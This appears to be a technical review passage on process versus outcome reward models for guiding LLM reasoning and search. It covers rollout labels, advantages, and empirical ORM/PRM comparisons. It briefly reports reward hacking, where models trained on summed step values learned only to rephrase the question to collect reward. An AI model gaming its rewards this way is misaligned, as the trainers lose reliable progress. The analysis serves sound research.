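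A different problem with the simple mark is that bad prefixes can be marked "good". A nearly hopeless prefix with a value of 0.05 gets at least one success in 8 tries about a third of the time. The kennel solution that began with 3 × 5 = 16 would almost always be marked "good", because its value was 0.70.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. For a ten-step solution, 8 rollouts after each of the first nine steps produce 360 further steps, as much text as 36 whole solutions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) decided against rollout labels for this reason in their system, described in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*.

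Emadi also warns that correlated rollouts add little information. If the results of any two rollouts from a prefix have correlation ρ, then W rollouts give as much information as W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 500 rollouts are equivalent to about 5 independent ones. But rollouts that a model samples independently from one fixed prefix aren't correlated in this sense, so the limit doesn't apply to measuring that prefix's value. It matters more for training a scorer, which must evaluate prefixes outside its training data. For training, 5 rollouts from each of 100 prefixes are probably more useful than 500 from one.

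### Giving every prefix the final result

A cheaper method gives every prefix of a solution the same label, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 already learned this way. Many of the individual labels are misleading, since a good first line gets a 0 whenever the model makes a mistake later. But the errors average out. Suppose 400 solutions to a problem begin with the same line and 300 of them end correctly. The scorer has to give that line a single score v, and its squared error over the 400 solutions is

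300 × (1 − v)² + 100 × v².

The error is smallest at v = 0.75, the share of solutions that succeeded. With enough data, a scorer that minimises this error therefore learns the value of each prefix. Yu and colleagues (2023) called such scorers outcome-supervised value models and used them to choose among partial solutions.

Labelling one ten-step solution with rollouts takes as much compute as sampling 36 new solutions, which would give 360 labelled prefixes. Each of those labels would be based on one result instead of eight, so this method relies on the scorer to recognise similar prefixes and average over their results.

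Jiang and colleagues also relied on final answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to assess whole solutions and used it to guide a tree search. They found that the model could also judge individual steps to some extent, although its training labels described only whole solutions.

### When a scorer has seen only finished solutions

A scorer that never saw prefixes during training can score them unreliably. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Outcomes to Processes*, using pairs of chatbot replies in which people had preferred one reply. They cut both replies off at the same point and had ORMs score the beginnings. The beginning of the preferred reply scored higher in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and in 60% after 50 tokens, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

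One proposal is that a scorer should be consistent: if one finished reply scores higher than another, each of its prefixes should score at least as high as the other's matching prefix. As a strict rule, this is too demanding. Suppose the best and worst solutions to a problem both begin with line A, and a mediocre one begins with line B. A must score at least as high as B because the best solution outscores the mediocre one, and B must score at least as high as A because the mediocre one outscores the worst. The two lines must then have equal scores, so the scores can't help a search choose between them.

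Their fix is less strict than their definition. It cuts each pair of replies at random points and trains the scorer to give the beginning of the better reply a higher score. A second reward model removes pairs where it scores the other beginning higher, and gives more weight to pairs where it is more confident. Similar beginnings can appear in both better and worse replies, so the scorer learns roughly how often such a beginning belongs to the better reply, which is close to a value. After this training, agreement at 50 tokens rose to about 65%.

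Xie and colleagues also tested the repair on GSM8K, with these results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy with the ORM | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scores adjust the choice of every token | 45.5% | 52.5% |
| Beam search over chunks of text | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Best-of-8 | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5% | 65.5% |

Without search, the model got 54.0%, so letting the ORM influence every token was worse than not searching, and the repair didn't fully make up for the loss. The repair helped most in best-of-8, which scores only finished solutions. Much of the improvement must therefore come from better judgement of finished solutions, perhaps because the repair involved extra training on mathematics. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test of about 200 problems, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

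### Reading step scores from two models' probabilities

Yuan and colleagues (2024) get step scores from a model trained only on labels for whole solutions. They start with two copies of a language model and train one. The reward for a solution is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the solution's probability under the trained copy divided by its probability under the original. They train the copy to give right solutions higher rewards than wrong ones.

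The probability of a solution is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per step. Each term can serve as a step score:

score of step a after prefix s = β × ln( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ),

where π is the trained copy and π_ref the original.

In the ideal case, these scores are closely related to advantages, since both measure the change in a forecast. The ideal copy multiplies the original probability of each solution by exp(r/β), where r is the solution's true reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Let Z(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's continuations of prefix s. The score of a step then equals β ln Z after the step minus β ln Z before it.

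The three candidate first lines of the kennel solution had advantages of −0.15, +0.10 and +0.25. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.5, their ideal scores would be −0.11, +0.06 and +0.14. These scores have the same signs and order as the advantages.

In practice, a trained copy only approximates this ideal. Training constrains only the sum of the step scores over a whole solution, so a score that is too high for one step can cancel one that is too low for another.

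### How much can totals reveal about steps?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied this cancellation problem mathematically. They consider a fixed set of solutions in which each solution comes with only its total reward R, and they estimate the step rewards by regression. The regression chooses the function r̂ that minimises

the sum over all solutions of ( r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R )²,

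where H is the number of steps. This is like working out the prices on a menu from bills that show only totals.

Suppose every customer orders a starter and a main course, and the bills include every combination. If the estimated prices reproduce every total, the only possible error is that all the starters are too high by some amount and all the main courses too low by the same amount, or the reverse. The estimated total for any combination is still correct. But if people ordered soup only with fish and fish only with soup, the estimates could be £3 too high for soup and £3 too low for fish and still match every bill. The estimated total for soup with steak would then be wrong.

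The theorem generalises this example. Suppose one uses the estimated rewards to judge or train a new model. The difference between the new model's estimated and true average reward is then at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √( C × ln(M/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of solutions in the data, M is the number of reward functions the regression can choose from (the true one must be among them), and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage C is the largest factor by which the new model is more likely than the old model, which produced the data, to reach a particular state and take a particular step there.

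To keep the error fixed, n has to grow in proportion to C × H³, so doubling the number of steps takes at most eight times as much data. The data needed to learn from true step rewards also grows with C, so Jia and colleagues conclude that total rewards are no worse than step rewards, up to a factor that is polynomial in H. The obvious earlier analysis used the coverage of whole solutions, which can be exponentially worse. In the earlier coin example with 20 symbols, the coverage factor is about a million for the whole string but only 2 for any single symbol, as long as the state doesn't record the earlier choices.

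In ordinary text, the state does record them, because it is the whole prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions, so C in this example is a million again. The guarantee for true step rewards includes the same factor, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but neither guarantee is much use when C is this large. The theorem is most informative when many prefixes lead to the same situation. In the kennel problem, for example, several ways of adding up the food all lead to 21 kg a day.

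A regression that correctly predicts the total reward for a solution may still produce step scores that are useless for search. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, the regression can fit the data perfectly by assigning the whole reward to the last step and none to the others. Those scores are enough to define the goal of training, but they don't help a beam search choose between two candidates for the third step.

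The theorem concerns the number of solutions needed for learning, not the number of attempts a search needs on a new problem. Perfect prefix scores can reduce the number of attempts exponentially. Outcome labels may be enough to train a scorer, but the search may still need that scorer to judge prefixes.

### Why advantages are safer than values as training rewards

Jia and colleagues also prove that one score derived from rollouts, the advantage, can safely serve as a step reward in training. This holds for the advantage under any model, even a bad one. The intermediate values cancel, as they do with the potentials of Ng and colleagues, so the behaviour that maximises the total advantage also maximises the final reward.

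The value after each step (the Q-function) has no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner who maximises the sum of these values can lose at least a third of the maximum reward. For example, suppose that in a two-step problem, option A earns 2/3 whatever the second step is, while option B earns 1 if the second step is right and 0 otherwise. The model that supplies the values always gets option B's second step wrong. The values sum to 4/3 along option A (2/3 + 2/3) and to 1 along option B with the right second step (0 + 1), so the learner chooses A and earns 2/3 instead of 1.

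Text solutions can also get longer, which makes the problem worse. If restating the question is a step with a value of 0.6, a model collects another 0.6 each time it does so. Setlur and colleagues saw something similar when they used values from a strong model as training rewards. The trained models learned only to rephrase the question.

This is a problem for training, which sums the step rewards. A beam search that ranks prefixes by their latest value doesn't sum them, so the result isn't evidence against using values in that kind of search.

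### Two arguments that step labels save data

Two works from 2026 argue that final outcomes are a poor substitute for step labels. Emadi studies how much a final result can reveal about an early step. In his model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step, and at most a fraction η of the difference survives. (He measures the difference by how easily data can tell the two cases apart.) If the difference is Δ² just after step t, the number of final results needed to detect it is at least about

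1 / (η^(H−t) × Δ²).

The number of solutions needed to judge a step grows exponentially with the number of steps left. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. Judging a step with 20 steps left takes about 68 times as many solutions as judging the last step, and with 50 left it takes about 38,000 times as many.

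In this example, however, the early steps hardly affect the final answer. With 50 steps to come, being on track instead of off track raises the chance of success by only 0.9^50, or about half a percentage point, because later steps so often fix mistakes or introduce new ones. A search for correct final answers therefore loses little by ignoring whether an early step is right, though this would matter much more if every step had to be correct.

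The situation is different if mistakes are permanent. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of going wrong and the model can never recover. An early mistake then makes success impossible, so it is important to detect, but it is also easier to detect. From a good prefix with 50 steps to go, the model succeeds about once in 13 attempts, and a single success proves that the prefix contained no fatal mistake.

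The proof also covers only tests based solely on final results. A learner that can read the intermediate steps may do better. For instance, it could first learn which late prefixes tend to succeed, then judge earlier prefixes by which of these they lead to.

Emadi explains that his result doesn't conflict with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because coverage in his setting gets exponentially worse with the number of steps, and their bound then also allows the amount of data needed to grow exponentially. Even on Emadi's account, not every step needs a label. In his example of a 50-stage manufacturing process with η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 final results, those results are informative about roughly the last 47 stages, so a single check in the middle is enough.

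The gap is much smaller in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026) that compares using final-answer labels and step labels to train a verifier to judge whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. According to the thesis, final-answer labels require about H/ln H times as many examples as step labels, where H is the number of steps. That is about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100 steps.

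The argument uses H models that succeed equally often, each of which makes extra mistakes at a different step and slightly fewer elsewhere. A model's weak step is hard to identify from final answers, but it can be read directly from step labels. Step labels have this advantage only if different models can produce the same answers equally often through different steps, which Guo considers true of almost all models in practice.

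On MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8. The formula H/ln H predicts 5.4, or about 4.1 after correcting for errors in the step labels. This measurement is better evidence than the theorem. Guo acknowledges that the theorem's error bounds are too loose to be informative for an 8-billion-parameter model with a realistic amount of data. Dividing the two bounds also gives only a ratio of logarithms, so the factor H/ln H depends on the separate argument about the hidden weak step.

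A ratio of 6.7 is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which holds only up to polynomial factors. With H = 20 steps, H³ is 8,000, so their bound allows much larger gaps. They also study learning how to act from rewards, whereas Guo trains a verifier.

A factor of 6.7 can still matter to someone with a limited set of problems, but it doesn't determine which labels take less work to produce. Checking a final answer with a program takes almost no work, while a person may need several minutes to read a 20-step solution.

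### Measuring progress with a different model

Any model's advantage is safe to use as a training reward, but some models' advantages are more informative than others. Setlur and colleagues suggest measuring advantage under a separate model, which they call the prover. The prover generates completions from the prefix before a step and from the prefix after it, and the step's score is the change in the prover's success rate. They call a scorer trained to predict this change a process advantage verifier.

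The equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49 illustrate why the choice of prover matters. One solution begins by eliminating y, which is a good step. Another begins with the false claim that 10x + 9y = 25. A very strong prover recovers from the error by starting again, so it gets the right answer after either step and gives both an advantage of zero. A very weak prover fails after either step, which also gives both an advantage of zero. A prover of medium strength succeeds only after the good step, so its success rate distinguishes the two.

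One can make provers of different strengths from a single model by giving it K attempts and a perfect check of the answers. The coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^K, then gives the prover's chance of success from a prefix. Suppose a step raises p from 0.05 to 0.15:

| Prover | Success before the step | Success after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
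| Best of 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Best of 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Setlur and colleagues prove that a prover helps training more if its advantages vary widely among the steps that the base model (the one being improved) might take, as long as they don't conflict too much with the base model's own advantages. So a prover can be weaker than the model it helps. Using the base model as its own prover adds nothing in training, because the base model's advantages differ from its values only by an amount that is the same for every possible next step, and that amount has no effect on the average update.

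They tested the idea with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, and trained the scorers on rollouts, without human step labels. Their beam search ranks each prefix by

the estimated value under the base model + α × the estimated advantage under the prover,

where α is a constant. For each prefix it keeps, the search samples three possible next steps. At the end, an ORM chooses among the finished solutions.

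This search was 8% to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. It also matched the accuracy of best-of-128 with less compute. The reduction is a factor of 1.5 to 5 in the paper's abstract, but a factor of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest in the experimental section. These figures exclude the compute for the rollouts used to train the scorers.

Part of the gain came from scoring prefixes during the search. Using the new scorer only to rank the 9-billion-parameter model's finished solutions improved on the ORM by about 4%. Beam search needed about eight times as much compute with the base model's value alone as with the combined score, which supports the claim that advantages help when a search has limited room to explore.

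The strength of the prover mattered as predicted. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the provers came from models of other sizes, the smallest model did best with the medium-sized prover, and the medium-sized model did best with the largest. The largest model did better with the medium-sized prover than with the largest.

Setlur and colleagues also used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its well-rewarded solutions more likely. Adding the prover's advantage made the trained models more than 7% more accurate than using outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Outcome rewards penalise every step of a failed solution equally, but the prover's advantage can still reward the steps that made progress. The original 2-billion-parameter model was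 the best prover for both the 2- and the 9-billion-parameter model, although both soon outperformed it during training.

### Estimating a prefix's promise during the search

A search can also do without a trained step scorer by running rollouts on the new problem itself. The method of Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, works like this:

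1. The model writes K different beginnings, each 100 tokens long.
2. It completes each beginning m times, and an ORM scores the finished solutions.
3. For each beginning, the program looks only at the highest scores (the top 10% in their experiments) and fits the upper end of a bell curve to them. From this curve it predicts the best score that N completions would produce.
4. It spends the rest of the budget on the beginning with the highest prediction and returns the best solution found.

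With their settings, half of a 1,000-solution budget goes to generating about 66 completions for each of seven or eight beginnings. The other half goes to generating more completions of the winning beginning.

They use the highest scores because the search will return only the best solution. Suppose completions of beginning A have an average score of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and completions of beginning B have an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of 500 draws from a bell curve lies about three standard deviations above the average, so the best completion should score about 8 for A and 10 for B, even though A has the higher average. This reasoning depends on graded scores. If each solution simply passes or fails, the beginning with the highest average is also the most likely to produce at least one success.

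In a simplified model where scores follow bell curves, Li and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget N, the method does at least as well as best-of-N with a budget of N^(1+γ). The constant γ depends on how much of the variation comes from the beginnings and how much from the completions. If the two vary equally, γ is 0.125, so the method with a budget of 1,000 would do at least as well as best-of-N with a budget of about 2,400.

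They tested the method on competition problems and report higher scores than best-of-N at every budget. It also scored higher than a version that chose the beginning with the highest average. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper's numbers conflict. For example, a Qwen model's total score with best-of-1,000 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, is 247.1 in one place and 337.9 in another. The scores also come from the same ORM that guided the search, and the paper doesn't report how many answers were right. The search found solutions that the ORM rated more highly, which helps only to the extent that the ORM rates finished solutions accurately.

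## Which reward model picks the better finished solution?

In mathematics, a PRM trained on good step labels usually picks better finished solutions than an ORM does. On questions from a wider range of subjects, the two have done about equally well, and the best scorer has been a language model that writes a critique of the whole solution before giving a verdict. All these comparisons use best-of-N, so the reward model only chooses among finished solutions.

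### Turning step scores into one number

A PRM gives one score per step, so the program has to combine them before it can rank finished solutions. Common rules are to take the lowest score, to multiply all the scores, or to use only the last one. Here are three solutions to the same problem, with invented scores:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | **0.85** | 0.38 | 0.85 |
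| B | 0.99, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.70 | **0.66** | 0.95 |
| C | 0.90, 0.40, 0.80, 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.28 | **0.98** |

Each rule ranks a different solution first. A scores highest by the minimum because it has no very doubtful step. B scores highest by the product, largely because it is short. Every extra step multiplies the product by a number below 1, so a 30-step solution with 0.98 at every step gets 0.55, the same as a three-step solution with 0.82 at every step. C scores highest by the last step. Its second step looked wrong, but the solution seems to have recovered.

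The last score suits a PRM that predicts the final result, like the one in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026). The solution is complete by the last step, so that score serves the same purpose as an ORM's. The minimum and the product suit a PRM that scores each step for correctness. Neither can increase as steps are added, so later steps can't make up for the 0.40 that C received for its second step.

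### What human step labels added in mathematics

The best-known evidence for PRMs comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). They had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems, and released the labels as PRM800K. To get more out of each label, they looked for solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, because the PRM must have missed a mistake in each one. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

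The team then generated 1,860 solutions for each test problem. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. It picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest mathematics, with 100 solutions each, the PRM got 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The ORM beat majority voting only on the contest questions.

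These numbers don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two models learned from different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of random samples, while the PRM's was full of wrong solutions that looked right. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of labels:

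- a label for each step, from the large PRM
- one label for the whole solution, from the large PRM
- one label for the whole solution, from checking the final answer

In the test, each reward model chose among 500 solutions per problem. Training on step labels gave the best results at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of labels from final answers.

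The second- and third-place models were both trained on labels for whole solutions, so scoring steps doesn't explain the gap between them. A final-answer check approves solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, such as the one about face masks, while the large PRM can reject them. Part of the ordinary ORM's deficit therefore came from being trained to approve such solutions.

The gap between first and second place is better evidence for step labels. Step labels and outcome labels carry the same information about an entirely correct solution, but when a solution contains a mistake, step labels also show where the first one is. An ORM has to infer this by comparing many solutions, which is hardest on difficult problems because almost every solution contains a mistake and another "wrong" label adds little information.

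Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's whole-solution labels the fairer baseline, but invite readers to decide for themselves. Which baseline is fairer depends on whether there is an answer key, since labeling outcomes with a key takes almost no work. Without a key, a person has to look for the first mistake to know whether the solution is right, so recording its position takes hardly any extra work.

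Their curves may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference a year earlier. A small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared as more were added.

### Four kinds of reward model in fourteen subjects

Most comparisons of this kind used mathematics, and they often built the competing reward models on different language models. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2025) compared four kinds of reward model built on the same underlying language models.

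Two of the four are *discriminative*, meaning they read a solution and output numbers directly. The discriminative ORM gives one number for the whole solution. The discriminative PRM gives one for each step, and the program uses the lowest.

The other two are *generative*. They write a critique in ordinary text, then a verdict. The score is the probability of "Yes" as the verdict divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", averaged over 10 or 16 separately written critiques. The generative ORM gives one verdict on the whole solution. The generative PRM gives a verdict on each step, stops at the first step it labels wrong, and approves the solution only if it labels no step wrong.

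To train the generative models, Lee and colleagues had a larger model, QwQ-32B, write critiques and kept those that agreed with the known labels. Critiques for the generative ORM had to agree only on the final verdict, while those for the generative PRM had to agree on every step up to the first mistake.

In mathematics, the team trained all four reward models on PRM800K and had them choose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, whose smaller version did worse than majority voting. Both generative models did better still, with the ORM slightly ahead of the PRM. The ORMs' labels were unusually strict, because a solution counted as right only if people had marked every step correct. The comparison therefore resembles the one between the top two models in Lightman and colleagues' controlled experiment, where the discriminative PRM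 also beat the discriminative ORM.

The wider test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, history, engineering and health. This time the ORMs' labels came from the answer key, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model, labelled the steps. The table gives accuracy when the reward models chose among 16 solutions written by each of five models. The last column shows how often at least one of the 16 was right.

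| Model writing the solutions | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
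| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

The two discriminative models perform about equally, averaging 65.6% for the ORM and 65.4% for the PRM. The generative ORM is ahead in every row and averages 69.2%. Lee and colleagues describe the generative PRM as uncompetitive, which is fair for small numbers of solutions. When choosing among four, it averaged 60.9%, while the discriminative models got more than 62%. With 16, it matched them at 65.5% but was still almost four points behind the generative ORM.

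The generative ORM was also the best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative models clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative models depended less on varied training data. Training a separate model for each subject lowered the discriminative models' accuracy a lot and the generative models' accuracy only a little.

The generative ORM is prompted to verify the solution step by step, and its critiques cover individual steps, although it is trained only on labels for the final answer and never outputs a step score. Its success is therefore evidence that step *labels* aren't needed, but it doesn't show that a scorer can ignore the steps.

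Each reward model scored the same number of solutions, but the models used different amounts of compute. Scoring one solution took 0.0571 seconds with the generative ORM, 0.0306 with the generative PRM and 0.0005 with either discriminative model. The generative ORM, the best scorer, took more than 100 times as long as the discriminative models, and a user could have used that time to generate more solutions.

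### Why did PRMs lose their lead outside mathematics?

Lee and colleagues' first explanation is that a solution can recover from a mistake. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but end with the right answer. Both kinds of PRM were much worse than the ORMs at approving these solutions. Increasing the reward models' size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse.

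This test can't distinguish an accurate scorer from a lenient one, because every solution in it has the right answer and a scorer that approved everything would get full marks. The ORMs are also unlikely to have learned to recognise recoveries, because their training data in mathematics labelled a solution "wrong" if any step was wrong, even if it ended correctly. They may have approved these solutions because they were worse at noticing the mistakes. Some of the 15.3% probably reached the right answer by luck, like the face-mask solution, and a PRM that is meant to check reasoning should reject those.

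The team checked whether the ORMs had just memorised which answer belongs to which question. They kept the last step of each solution and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, and dropped more for the larger models, so the ORMs must have been using the earlier steps rather than relying purely on memorised answers. The test doesn't show that they check those steps carefully, since a scorer could give a low score to steps that obviously don't fit the answer and still miss a subtle mistake.

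Using the last step's score instead of the lowest didn't help on MMLU-Pro. Averaged over the five models in the table, the discriminative PRM got 65.4% with the minimum, 65.2% with the product, 64.5% with the last step and 64.1% with the mean. If recoveries were the main problem, the last step's score should have done better, because a late score can take the recovery into account. But the last score might be unreliable, since the PRM's training stopped at the first wrong step of each solution and never covered what comes after a mistake.

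#### Errors that build up with length

The second explanation is that a PRM has more chances to be wrong about a longer solution. Suppose it gives a falsely low score to 2% of correct steps. If the program rates each solution by its lowest step score, a correct solution with 5 steps has about a 10% chance of being rated too low. With 30 steps, the chance is about 45%.

Lee and colleagues prove a related result for PRMs that multiply their scores. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the final score is the sum of the errors for each step. If T is the number of steps, the average squared error is at least

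(σ² − 2kρ) × T.

Here σ² is the average variance of the error at one step, k is the number of steps over which errors can be related, and ρ limits how strongly nearby errors can cancel. If errors at different steps are unrelated and σ² = 0.01, the typical error over T steps is at least 0.1 × √T, which puts the final score off by a factor of about 1.2 for 4 steps and 2.7 for 100. For ORMs, the paper gives a bound that doesn't depend on length.

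The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the proof assumes that an ORM's error has a limit that doesn't grow with the solution's length, and longer solutions may well be harder for an ORM to judge too. The proof also assumes that a right final answer means every step was right, so it leaves out solutions that recover from a mistake. The experiments used the minimum of the step scores instead of their product, although the false-alarm example suggests that the minimum has the same problem.

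The measurements support this explanation better for the generative PRM than for the discriminative one. Both PRMs became worse at recognising right answers as solutions got longer, while the ORMs were less affected. The team also tested whether a reward model's gain over majority voting was smaller in subjects with longer solutions. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between solution length and gain was −0.608 for the generative PRM and only −0.058 for the discriminative PRM. With 14 subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 could easily be chance, so this comparison gives no evidence that length hurts the discriminative PRM.

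#### Noisy labels and missing long examples

The third explanation is that automatic step labels are often wrong. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM got much worse, while the generative PRM was less affected. The labels for MMLU-Pro had another weakness, because the labelling model was instructed to mark a step as bad if it was wrong, off-topic or hard to verify, or if it led to a dead end. A PRM trained on these labels learns a mixture of correctness and usefulness.

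Better labels should then help, and the team tried to improve them by relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which replaced about 60% of the labels. The discriminative PRM's accuracy when choosing among 16 solutions rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, still below the generative ORM's 70.0%. Unless the new labels were nearly as bad as the old ones, label noise explains only a small part of the gap.

The last explanation applies only to the generative PRM. Its training critiques were kept only if they agreed with the label of every step up to the first mistake, which is harder for long solutions. If a critique agrees with each label 95% of the time, it passes this filter 77% of the time for a correct 5-step solution but 36% of the time for a correct 20-step one. In the real data, the filter kept 28% of critiques for the generative PRM (13.5% in engineering) and 51% for the generative ORM. As a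 result, the PRM trained mostly on short solutions and then had to judge longer ones.

The generative PRM also gained least over majority voting in the subjects with the biggest mismatch in length, with a correlation of −0.625. But these subjects tend to have long solutions, so this correlation and the earlier one of −0.608 may measure the same thing. The team tested the effect of the mismatch directly by relaxing the filter so that 45.5% of critiques survived, nearly as many as for the ORM. The mismatch fell by about a third, but accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%.

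None of the attempted fixes closed the gap, so the cause remains uncertain. One simple possibility is that the generative PRM stops at the first step it marks as wrong, so a single false alarm is enough to reject a good solution. The generative ORM, by contrast, can flag a possible error, continue through the solution and then revise its assessment.

All of these results depend on questions with known answers. The answer key supplied the ORMs' labels on MMLU-Pro and was also the standard for judging each reward model's choices. A PRM lost a point when it correctly rejected a lucky guess, and lucky guesses are fairly common with ten choices per question. The experiments don't show which reward model would be best for tasks like giving legal advice or writing a research plan, where there may be no answer key to train an ORM with.

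### Do newer reward models change the picture?

In mathematics, work from 2026 confirms the advantage of step labels. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained several reward models on the same data, with step labels that came from rollouts. Their own, the conditional reward model, estimates for each step the probability h that the solution goes wrong there, given that it hasn't gone wrong before. The probability that the whole solution is right is then

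(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

An ordinary PRM learns to score each step separately, and someone chooses a rule for combining the scores afterwards. Here, training raises the product of the step scores for solutions with right answers, lowers it for the others, and also rewards the model for placing the first mistake at the labelled step. Having many steps should therefore hurt a correct solution's score less, because training treats a low product for a correct solution as an error.

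The test set was MATH500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues used, with 8 to 128 solutions per problem. Averaged over the five sample sizes, a reward model with 3 billion parameters reached 50.6% accuracy as an ORM, 54.7% as an ordinary PRM and 55.7% as a conditional model. For a reward model built from a different 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 45.8%, 48.5% and 50.2%. Majority voting reached 45.4%. With both reward models, step labels raised accuracy more than the new way of combining scores did.

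In another experiment, they trained the product on outcomes alone by removing the labels that located the first mistake and keeping everything else. Accuracy with 128 solutions fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below majority voting, and without those labels it also declined as the number of solutions grew. Accuracy was 47.6% with a tenth of the location labels and 55.0% with half of them. An ordinary ORM trained without any location labels got 49.2%, so the drop to 38.2% reflects a weakness of this particular model, not of outcome labels in general.

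Outcome labels can still improve a reward model trained on step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that adding outcome labels to a conditional reward model raised its average accuracy on MATH500 from 72.1% to 73.4%. The paper's own method of combining the two kinds of label reached 74.4%.

Generative PRMs have also improved. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that reasons about each step in words, writes a short Python program to check it, runs the program and then gives a verdict. Its labels come from rollouts, but a step counts as good only if the value after it is at least 0.8 times the value before. A drop from 0.50 to 0.42 passes, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.30 fails. The older rule, which accepts any step with at least one successful rollout, would usually pass both.

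This model, with 7 billion parameters and 23,000 training examples, scored 75.2 out of 100 at finding mistakes in ProcessBench. A version that was trained on the same data but gave its verdict immediately scored 60.0. Most of the improvement came from the written reasoning, and running code added a little. The model also beat several discriminative PRMs at choosing among solutions to competition problems. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare it with an ORM, so their results don't answer the question that Lee and colleagues raised.

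Reasoning before judging doesn't guarantee a better choice. Zhang, Shan and colleagues ran the released GenPRM on their own sets of 16 solutions, where it scored 55.2%, the same as their ordinary PRM, which writes no critique. Their conditional model scored 56.4%. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show which design is better, but a good score for finding mistakes may not carry over to picking solutions.

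#### Reward models on unfamiliar problems

A bigger problem is that PRMs can fail on material that differs from their training data. *SPRM* (2026) tested several older PRMs on CollegeMath, a set of university-level problems. As the number of solutions rose from 8 to 64, the accuracy of a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data fell from 60.8% to 57.0%, and another's fell from 59.2% to 53.2%. Accuracy with majority voting rose from 70.1% to 72.0%. The paper reports each PRM's best result over several ways of transforming and combining its step scores, so a poor choice of method is unlikely to explain the decline. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar decline with their verifier.

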